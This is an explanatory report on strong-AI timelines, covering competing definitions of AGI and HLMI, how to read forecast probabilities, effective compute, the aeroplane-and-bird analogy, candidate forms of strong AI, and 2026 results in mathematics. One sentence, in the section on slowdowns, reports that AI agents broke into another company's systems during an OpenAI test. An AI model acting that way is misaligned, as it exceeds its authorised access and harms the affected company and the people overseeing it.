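# Strong AI timelines: when human-level machine intelligence might arrive and what form it could take

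## What strong AI means and what a timeline states

Strong AI is machine intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish estimates, called timelines, of when it will arrive. Careful timelines range from 2027 to late this century. Some of that spread is real disagreement about how fast the technology is moving, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

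### Two senses of "strong AI"

"Strong AI" originally meant the view that a computer running the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. The philosopher John Searle (1980) used the phrase this way in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, contrasting it with weak AI, the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind.

Searle thought strong AI was false, and his argument became famous as the Chinese room. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Told that a man got a burned hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. To test whether such a program understands the story, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook for matching the symbols by their shapes. People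 outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes symbols back, eventually so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything the computer does, Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

The obvious objection is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system (man, rulebook and scratch paper) does understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

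Whether or not Searle's argument works, it grants that the answers coming out of the room are perfect. A machine could therefore do every job on Earth and still not count as strong AI in his sense, so nobody could tell from what machines do that strong AI had arrived. Forecasters mostly want to know whether machines can do the jobs. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, cared mainly about what machines can do, and he also thought abilities were easier to predict than the particular designs that would deliver them. The later and now more common use of "strong AI" also refers to ability, and this report uses the term that way from here on, regardless of whether the machine understands anything.

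### AGI, HLMI and FAOL

The most common current name for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the term has no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions of AGI and closely related terms. (Language models drafted most of the report's text; the four researchers directed and checked it.) One definition, from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying how much counts as "most". Another compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of thinking, such as memory and reasoning, and gives it a percentage score.

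The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and proven forecasters who answer repeated surveys, uses a tighter definition. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"; Lee, 2026) reports that, under this definition, AGI must beat top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

Surveys of AI researchers use two other terms. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put both to researchers who had published at leading AI venues:

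- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply" than people can.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both questions, respondents had to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The typical answers were about seventy years apart, even though the questions look almost identical.

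The HLMI wording comes from a 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). An older definition of HLMI is much easier to meet. The researchers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the name for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey's wording has "every" instead of "most", and "better and more cheaply" instead of "at least as well". Even specialists mix the two up. At one point, Sarma and colleagues quote the easier wording beside the dates that Grace and colleagues collected with the harder one.

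An imaginary system shows how much this matters. Suppose a company sells an AI remote worker that outperforms top-10% professionals at 95% of desk work, costs three times as much as they do, and has no body.

| Definition | The imaginary remote worker |
|---|---|
| AGI in LEAP's sense, per Lee | Meets it: the quality is high enough, and three times the human cost is under the limit of five |
| AGI in OpenAI's sense | Unclear: it depends on how much valuable work is physical and what "most" means |
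| HLMI, per Grace and colleagues | Fails: it costs more than people do, and it can't wire a house |
| FAOL, per Grace and colleagues | Fails: electricians and surgeons are still out of its reach |

So AGI has arrived and HLMI hasn't, and nobody has disagreed about a single fact. Cutting the price wouldn't close the gap, because the house would still need wiring. (This assumes that "every task" includes manual ones. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents pictured physical work when asked about occupations and forgot it when asked about tasks.)

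Muehlhauser tried to make the easier version of HLMI precise by requiring a machine to match a median worker in 95% of occupations, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human cost. He acknowledged that other numbers would give a different milestone. He also noted that, under any definition of this kind, a machine that has just reached human level at the last occupation will probably be far above human level at most of the others. A date for HLMI is therefore the date when the last ability reaches human level, and the world could have changed a great deal before then.

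### How to read a timeline

Nobody can name the year strong AI will arrive, so forecasters estimate the probability that it will arrive by a given year. They usually give three dates, for example 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2070.

Under this timeline, the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The 40 percentage points between those dates cover three years, or about 13 points a year. The next 40 points are spread over the forty years to 2070, at about one point a year. The last 10 points cover everything after 2070, including the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

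The 50% date is the median, and it is the number that headlines report. This forecaster's median is 2030, so they see a 50% chance that AGI will not arrive by then, and a 10% chance that it will take more than forty years. The headline "Forecaster expects AGI in 2030" omits this uncertainty and makes it sound as if 2031 would be a surprise. A second forecaster, who says 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2033, has the same median but sees only a 10% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2033.

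The average date depends on how far the long tail extends. Placing each slice of the first forecast at roughly its midpoint, and the last tenth at 2090, gives an average of around 2043, thirteen years after the median. Moving the last tenth to 2200 raises the average to 2054 but leaves the median unchanged.

The same is true of averages across people. Müller and Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists for their 10%, 50% and 90% dates for the easier HLMI. In Muehlhauser's summary, the median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070, and the mean answers were 2034, 2072 and 2168. A few scientists gave very late dates, which pulled the mean 90% date almost a century past the median.

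A third summary is the mode, the single most likely year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, takes its title from the mode. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note in November 2025 to clarify this.

A timeline's date can refer to when an AI capability becomes possible or to when people use it. Most AI researchers forecast when it becomes possible. Grace and colleagues counted an individual task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year if it chose to. Their HLMI and FAOL questions both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Economists more often forecast effects on jobs and output. Sarma and colleagues point out that "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" could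 both be right.

The delay between the two can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old delays may be a poor guide. The two are also easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording rules out that requirement.

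Forecasts also rest on assumptions. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

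Whether a forecast assumes no slowdown can change its probability considerably. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in 2026 after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress, as did employees of several labs. As an illustration, suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown and 10% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Their unconditional forecast is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so the milestone goes from likely to slightly unlikely even though their view of the technology hasn't changed.

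Lee reports that LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI had arrived before 2100. LEAP's headline date of 2050 is the median if that happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

### Compute and effective compute

Several ways of estimating a date rest on how much calculation goes into building an AI system. Compute is the field's word for computing resources. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these steps that went into training it. For a sense of scale, ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second will get through about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a hundred days. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is a speed. Training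 compute is a total.)

More chips are only half the story, because methods improve too. As Muehlhauser put it, "Great algorithms compensate for lacking hardware", and the reverse holds as well. Algorithmic progress is the name for improvements that get the same result from less compute. Effective compute multiplies the two together:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

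If a lab uses three times as much training compute as last year, and better methods halve the compute needed for any given result, its effective compute has grown sixfold. After three such years, it has grown 216-fold (6 × 6 × 6). Because growth compounds, yearly gains that look modest can produce startling forecasts, and a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast after a decade.

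The measure is rough. Hardware and software are hard to separate, since many of the best methods succeeded because of a particular kind of chip. The same amount of compute can also produce a better or worse model. For that reason, Sarma and colleagues call thresholds based on such inputs crude, and they add that companies often don't disclose the figures.

### A forecast that nobody can score

These definitions are meant to let people check later whether a forecast came true. The investor Nathan Benaich ends his annual review of the field with predictions for the next twelve months and publicly grades them the year after. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, which anyone can check in a year. The ninth, which reads in full "AGI 2027," is harder to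 check because it doesn't define AGI.

Under the grading rules in the State of AI Report (2026), every prediction has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". This prediction has only a deadline. If the imaginary remote worker went on sale in December 2027, Benaich could grade it a hit under LEAP's definition or a miss under the HLMI definition, and nobody could show that he was wrong.

By comparison, one prediction from the year before was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that advertising spending on such agents would hit $5 billion. Neither figure could be established, so the prediction was counted as a miss. Lee considers it the most useful of that year's predictions because the missed threshold still provided some information, namely that agents do buy things, but not yet on that scale.

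Lee also defends "AGI 2027", suggesting that it may be more a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement, and that leaving AGI undefined could even be honest, since the choice of definition largely determines the date. That may be right, but then readers learn only that Benaich finds progress very fast, and they get no prediction that events in 2027 could confirm or refute.

How close the systems of December 2026 come to strong AI also depends on the definition. They are strongest at software and at research on AI itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company now merges, and finds that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. The best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from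 seconds in 2023, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In mathematics, Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, counts nine solutions in one collection of open problems, four of which AI found on its own. People still set the tasks and supervise most of the research at Anthropic, where Claude led 26% of the measured work on new models in August, up from under 1% in February. The systems' abilities are also uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Robots are well behind, and one of the better robot models scored 66% on its maker's own measure of success at unfamiliar tasks.

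## Whether machine intelligence will resemble ours: the comparison with birds and fish

People who think about strong AI often compare it to the aeroplane. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings like birds, and submarines cross the water without swimming like fish. A machine may likewise do a mind's work differently from a brain. This is easy to overlook because the human brain is the only example anyone has of general intelligence, just as someone who had only ever seen birds might have concluded that all flight requires flapping. Like an aeroplane, a machine may also be far better than the natural version at some things and very bad at others.

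The flight comparison goes back at least to the 1970s. An article in *Creative Computing* (1977), a collection from an early computer magazine, granted that people had wasted a lot of effort on flapping machines, but suggested that they could build a flying machine once they understood the natural laws of bird flight.

The swimming version comes from *The threats to computing science*, a talk the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave in November 1984. He complained that the founders of the field had caused confusion about its purpose. Alan Turing had looked for a way to settle whether machines can think, and Dijkstra called that question "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". The rest of the talk is mostly about why programming is hard.

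Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford took the idea further by using it to criticise the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Their 1995 paper, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that making a program pass for human is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They called its section on flight "On Computational Wings" and reused that title for a 1998 article.

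Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more recent version of the comparison in 2025, in *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add the example of robot arms, which do the work of human arms but don't bleed when cut.

The comparison combines three claims: that it doesn't matter whether people call what a machine does "thinking", that a machine's internal workings can differ from ours, and that its strengths and weaknesses will too. Each claim needs separate evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

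### Does the word "think" matter?

In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ask whether machines can fly and whether they can swim. Most English speakers say machines can fly but can't swim, because "swim" in English implies moving body parts and "fly" doesn't. The Russian equivalent of "swim" does apply to ships, but this difference in wording doesn't change what a ship or submarine can do. English speakers haven't had thinking machines for long enough to settle how "think" applies to them.

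There isn't a general rule for when an artificial version of something counts as the real thing, either. When Friedrich Wöhler made urea artificially in 1828, chemists agreed that it was urea because it had the same properties as natural urea. A chemically perfect copy of Château Latour wouldn't be Château Latour, because it wasn't made at that vineyard. Searle thinks a program can only simulate a mind, and he points out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Russell and Norvig reply that a computer simulating addition really does add, and one simulating chess really does play chess.

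A computer that simulates addition really does add, while one that simulates a storm produces no rain. The work that matters for forecasting seems much more like addition. A correct tax return is correct no matter what prepared it, so a forecaster doesn't need to decide whether machines "think".

However, Dijkstra could dismiss the question of whether submarines swim because submarines already crossed oceans. In 1984 no machine did most of what a mind does, and a point about vocabulary couldn't show that one ever would.

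### Does a machine have to work like a brain?

Yudkowsky and Soares give a good example of how biology can mislead. A neuron needs about a millisecond to reset after it fires, while transistors can switch at 800 GHz, about eight hundred million times faster. (Whole processors run at a few GHz, so the practical gap is smaller, but it's still a factor of millions.) Someone who knew only about neurons might wrongly guess that any small computing element would need a similar rest, since otherwise evolution would have built faster ones. Unlike a transistor, though, a neuron also has to be a living cell.

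The parts can therefore be very different, but it's less clear that the design can be. The history of flight is more complicated than the standard story, in which the Wright brothers succeeded when they "stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels". *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) quotes that line from an edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Hayes and Ford tell the same story. They write that the Wrights separated the problems of engine power, lift, stability and steering, then solved them one at a time by whatever means worked, and that nobody discovered the airfoil, the curved cross-section that lets a wing produce lift, by looking at nature.

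That last claim is hard to believe. Leonardo da Vinci described the importance of a bird's curved wing in 1505, according to *Biological Engineering* (2025). The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal wrote *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*, and Hayes and Ford themselves say that he based his wings and tails on bird anatomy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* that birds influenced the Wrights in several ways, and that the study of flying animals is why modern jets have winglets on their wingtips.

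The Wright brothers gave up flapping but had little choice about keeping the wing, because anything heavier than air has to push air downwards to stay up, and a curved surface moving forwards does that well. The forum post *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* offers the blimp, which floats, as an example of flight by truly different means. It argues that today's AI is related to the brain as an aeroplane is to a bird, and that ordinary hand-written software is like the blimp.

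There is some truth in this, since today's AI systems are artificial neural networks, which researchers first built partly to model the brain. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) traces one important kind of network, used for recognising images, to research on the visual cortex of cats. It also traces reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to studies of how animals learn. But much of the biology was left out, and in the comparison with birds it would correspond to the feathers. The forum post concedes that brains probably don't use backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all artificial networks. It adds, without giving sources, that more lifelike neurons and learning rules tend to work worse.

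### Do networks and brains end up alike?

If physics pushed birds and aeroplanes towards the same wing, the structure of the world may push different learning systems towards the same internal picture of it. Researchers can test this in neural networks by comparing their representations, the long lists of numbers into which they turn each image or sentence. Two networks have similar representations if they place the same items near each other, such as cats closer to dogs than to lorries.

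In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they get larger and more capable. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that if brains share that model too, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

Part of the convergence turned out to be an artefact of measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the deeper networks will get a higher best score by chance. Using longer lists of numbers to represent each item also raises some scores by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the data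 so that items no longer matched, measured the remaining similarity, and counted only what exceeded it. The similarity in overall layout mostly disappeared, but networks still tended to have the same items as nearest neighbours, even when one was trained on images and the other on text. This convergence is real, but much weaker than a shared model of reality.

The best evidence on whether AI resembles the brain comes from language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls language models the best available models of the brain's language network, the regions that respond selectively to language. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 language models with brain scans and found that bigger models trained on more data looked more like the brain. If that trend had continued, one might have expected strong AI to be quite brain-like.

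The match between language models and the brain doesn't seem to have kept improving. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a study that followed models through training on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The match peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, and then levelled off or fell. It tracked how well the models handled the form of language, such as grammar, rather than how well they could use it. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) predicted brain responses about as well as larger ones.

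In vision, it is even clearer that better performance does not always make networks more like brains. Networks that recognised objects more accurately used to be better at predicting the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this held until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that level, more accurate networks matched the neurons less well. A network from 2023 that beat humans at the task was no closer to monkey vision than a small one from 2019.

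Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark which parts of a picture helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts the networks relied on. Here too, the most accurate networks had become less like people, and some relied on backgrounds and watermarks. Training networks on the human markings made them more like people again, so neural networks can resemble us in this way, but training for accuracy alone doesn't produce the resemblance.

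One experiment suggests that the remaining resemblance between brains and language models contributes to the models' linguistic skill. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to lose their match with brain recordings while trying to preserve their general ability to model language. These models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than comparison models that kept the match. Antonello and Huth offer a more modest explanation of the match, according to *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026). Brains and models may pick up the same useful features of language without computing in the same way or for the same purpose.

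The newest results, from *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026), complicate things a bit. The paper studied 14 networks trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, using recordings from six people watching *The Big Bang Theory*. The networks that were better at extracting standard features of brain activity were also more like one another, even across different designs. They also matched language models better, but in overall layout rather than in nearest neighbours, which is almost the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found. With six viewers and one television series, it's too early to make much of that.

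Neural networks and brains seem to share some basic features, but a network can far exceed human performance without becoming more like a brain. Aeroplanes are roughly similar in that they share some principles of flight with birds but can fly much faster without becoming more like them.

### Will it have the same strengths?

Hayes and Ford expected machines to be "superhumanly accomplished in some ways, curiously inept in others", which describes AI in 2026 well. They noted that aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, but doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea.

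They guessed wrong about where the gaps would be. They thought human conversation might always be beyond computers, but it is now one of the things computers do best. In 2022, Zador and colleagues expected most of the work in building general AI to lie in matching the abilities of animals, with a smaller step from there to human intelligence, because reasoning evolved late and rests on much older skills of sensing and moving. Since then, AI has solved open problems in mathematics, while robots remain well behind. We can predict from the flight comparison that machine abilities will be uneven, but not which ones will arrive late.

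Zador and colleagues also raise the best objection to the whole comparison, which is that aircraft designers aren't trying to match birds, whereas many AI researchers are trying to match people. Aircraft designers want speed, range and cargo capacity, and planes beat birds at all three. If they wanted a machine that could dart through a forest and settle on a branch, they'd be wise to study birds very closely.

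The comparison with flight matters for timelines because some definitions of human-level AI, such as HLMI, require machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. An equivalent definition of artificial flight would require an aircraft that beats birds at everything birds do. Aircraft have changed the world, but more than 120 years after the Wrights' first flight, none meets that standard. *Biological Engineering* notes that fixed-wing aircraft still hover and manoeuvre less well than animals, and that small machines with flapping wings now do better on precision and energy use.

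### What flight suggests about dates

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, used the history of flight to attack a common argument for long timelines. According to this argument, strong AI must be far off because the brain has some important property that nobody knows how to build and that took evolution a very long time to produce. Kokotajlo replied that someone in the 1890s, about a decade before powered flight, could have said the same about birds, because people didn't understand how birds soared for long distances without flapping or kept their balance in the air.

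His explanation is that evolution produces complicated, efficient designs whether or not simple ones would work. Suppose a very simple network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough for human-level AI. Evolution wouldn't have built it, because a brain that size would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal. Evolution would instead have packed the same abilities into a smaller and more intricate organ, so the brain would look just as mysterious as it does now.

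In terms of probability, evidence should change your mind only if it's more likely under one view than the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if strong AI is near ÷ chance of the evidence if it is far)

If you'd expect to see a baffling brain about equally in both cases, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and your odds should barely change. The brain's complexity is therefore almost no evidence either way, however many examples of it you give.

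Kokotajlo thinks an argument from the brain could succeed if it showed that strong AI needs the missing property and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. He sketches one based on learning from few examples, which people do much better than the networks of the time. Jobs such as running a company or designing new chips may not supply enough data for a slow learner, and making networks bigger may not close the gap. He finds this argument reasonable but isn't convinced, partly because he suspects that a clever sceptic in 1895 could have made an equally good case about energy efficiency or steering. Linsley and colleagues' results give him some support on vision, where networks reached human accuracy while resembling primate vision less.

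Kokotajlo guessed that engines had held flight back until they could match bird muscle in power for their weight, and he had an assistant collect data on historical engines. The Wrights' engine of 1903 produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram. Kokotajlo found that this was close to the figure for bird muscle, and that engines had improved steadily until they reached that level around the time of the first flight. He concluded that insight determined who invented the aeroplane, but that the decade of its invention depended on engines.

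The data are rough because Kokotajlo couldn't find figures for many engines, some of the steam figures include the weight of the whole locomotive, and the muscle figure comes from one species of bird. Still, human-powered flight offers a check. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle gives about a tenth of the power of bird muscle for its weight. Brooks notes that in the late 1890s human-powered flight was more than sixty years off, and that it required highly trained athletes even then. Its designers knew far more about aerodynamics than the Wrights did, but could barely manage it with such a weak engine.

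Brooks thinks the explanation based on engines leaves out the important part, which is control. Many earlier machines seemed to have enough power and lift but failed because nobody had worked out how to control an aircraft in the air. The most famous example is Samuel Langley's, which had an engine with several times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights' and crashed into the Potomac River twice in the last months of 1903. But the timing fits Kokotajlo's claim about the decade quite well, since the Wrights flew a few days after Langley's second crash, soon after engines had become good enough.

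The main question is whether computing power does for AI what engine power did for flight. Kokotajlo thinks it might, with the size of a network and the length of its training as the key quantities. He argues that with more power to spare, more designs work, so a good one is easier to find. He doesn't claim that enlarging a bad design makes it work. Leonardo's flying machine would still have crashed with an engine a hundred times stronger.

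One reason for doubt is that engineers can calculate how much power it takes to keep a given weight in the air, but nobody can do the equivalent for intelligence. The obvious benchmark is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime, but estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously, and the threshold for intelligence may not lie there. The second reason, raised by Brooks, is that flight was missing one big idea, control, whereas AI is missing at least a hundred. If he's right, computing power could pass the brain's level long before strong AI arrives. His number is a guess, though, and Kokotajlo would ask which of the hundred are necessary.

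The comparison can't settle whether machine intelligence will resemble ours, because it doesn't show whether today's AI is like an early aeroplane or something else that moves through the air. George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, warned that a flight researcher who ignores birds and just optimises a measure of flight "ends up creating a catapult". A catapult does very well if you measure only distance, but improving it will never give you an aeroplane. To find out which one today's AI resembles, we need to look at what it can do.

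Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence about when strong AI will arrive, because it's a single case. He wanted someone to check other cases where people tried to build what nature had already made. He thought that if most of them went like flight, they would be strong evidence for short timelines.

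## Forms strong AI could take, and what the systems of 2026 show

Researchers have proposed four main forms for strong AI: a simulation of a scanned human brain, a single general agent, a large collection of specialised services, and many copies of one trained model working in parallel. The form matters for timelines because it may affect whether a machine's abilities reach human level together or one at a time. The systems of 2026 are far better than people in some fields and much worse in others.

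### Copying a brain

The most direct way to get human-level intelligence would be to copy a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how this might work. A machine would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, software would turn the scans into a model of the neurons and their connections, and a computer would run the model. If the model were accurate enough, it would behave as the original person would, even if nobody understood how intelligence works.

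This form of AI would reach human level all at once, because memory, eyesight and common sense would all come with the brain.

Brain emulation also seems to be the form furthest from working. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), simulations of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some basic behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain correctly predict some of the neural activity behind feeding and grooming. For mice and humans, there are only proofs of concept. The main obstacle is a lack of data, since nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. Computing power is less of a problem, as researchers have already run simplified simulations at close to human scale.

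Mapping the connections between neurons is getting cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, falling towards $1 by 2030. But a human brain has around 86 billion neurons, so even at $1 each the map would cost about $86 billion. One researcher told MIT's McGovern Institute that a simulation would also need the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

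The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulation of a human brain is "likely a few decades away". If strong AI arrives much sooner, it will almost certainly take another form. AI could speed up neuroscience, but an AI good enough to cut decades of brain research to a few years might already be strong AI.

### Agents, services and copies

A general agent would be one system that can pursue almost any goal and learn whatever the goal requires. The idea fits a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, roughly the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent would use the same learning ability for everything, so better learning should improve its chemistry, negotiating and driving together, and its abilities should be fairly even.

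In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that AI needn't take this form. Companies want particular jobs done, so they might build one system to translate, another to design chips and another to diagnose illness. Other systems could take over the jobs involved in developing AI. Together, these systems could eventually do everything people do, and keep improving, without any one of them being a general agent. Abilities would then reach human level one at a time, as developers worked on them.

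In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. Millions of copies could run at once, each working faster than a human. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026 (Khoja and Hiscott, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, 2025).

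Many copies of a strong AI could run at once because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over a hundred days, so that its chips perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. Writing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. If it uses a trillion parameters, that's 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations, and the same chips could write almost 6 million tokens a second. They could therefore run more than half a million copies, each writing ten tokens a second, which is faster than anyone talks. The real number would be lower because chips work less efficiently when they generate text, but the world would still go from having no strong AI to having many copies of one almost immediately.

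Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so if one copy can't do a task, a million copies can't do it either. A country of human geniuses would have people who are good at different things, so they could make up for one another's weaknesses.

AI in 2026 looks most like Amodei's picture, but with important parts missing. The same Claude models write software and prove theorems, so they are more general than one might expect from Drexler's account. People still give them bounded tasks, though, much as they would order a service. Self-driving cars fit Drexler's account better because they run on systems built for driving.

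### Mathematics

At the end of 2025, AI could solve about 40% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. By September 2026 it could solve 94%, far sooner than nearly all forecasters expected, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had thought there might still be a large gap between problems like these and ones that need a new idea.

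AI closed any such gap within months. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result while trying. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude.

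The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Nobody could read that much, but nobody has to in order to know that it's right. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked instead:

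- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

A proof could also pass wrongly if it contained, by mistake or by design, an assumption that should have been proved. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, finding that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

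Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are:

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

In larger tables, both formulas multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and then combine the products for every possible choice. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> such products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. For the permanent, the work in the best known method roughly doubles with each extra row, even though the formula has only plus signs, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains. The new proofs establish that in any method that computes the permanent using only addition and multiplication, the work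 grows faster than every fixed power of the table's size.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur says the work goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* ("Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day"; 张, 2026). The proof doesn't settle the better-known question of whether P equals NP, and the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks settling that will take new methods.

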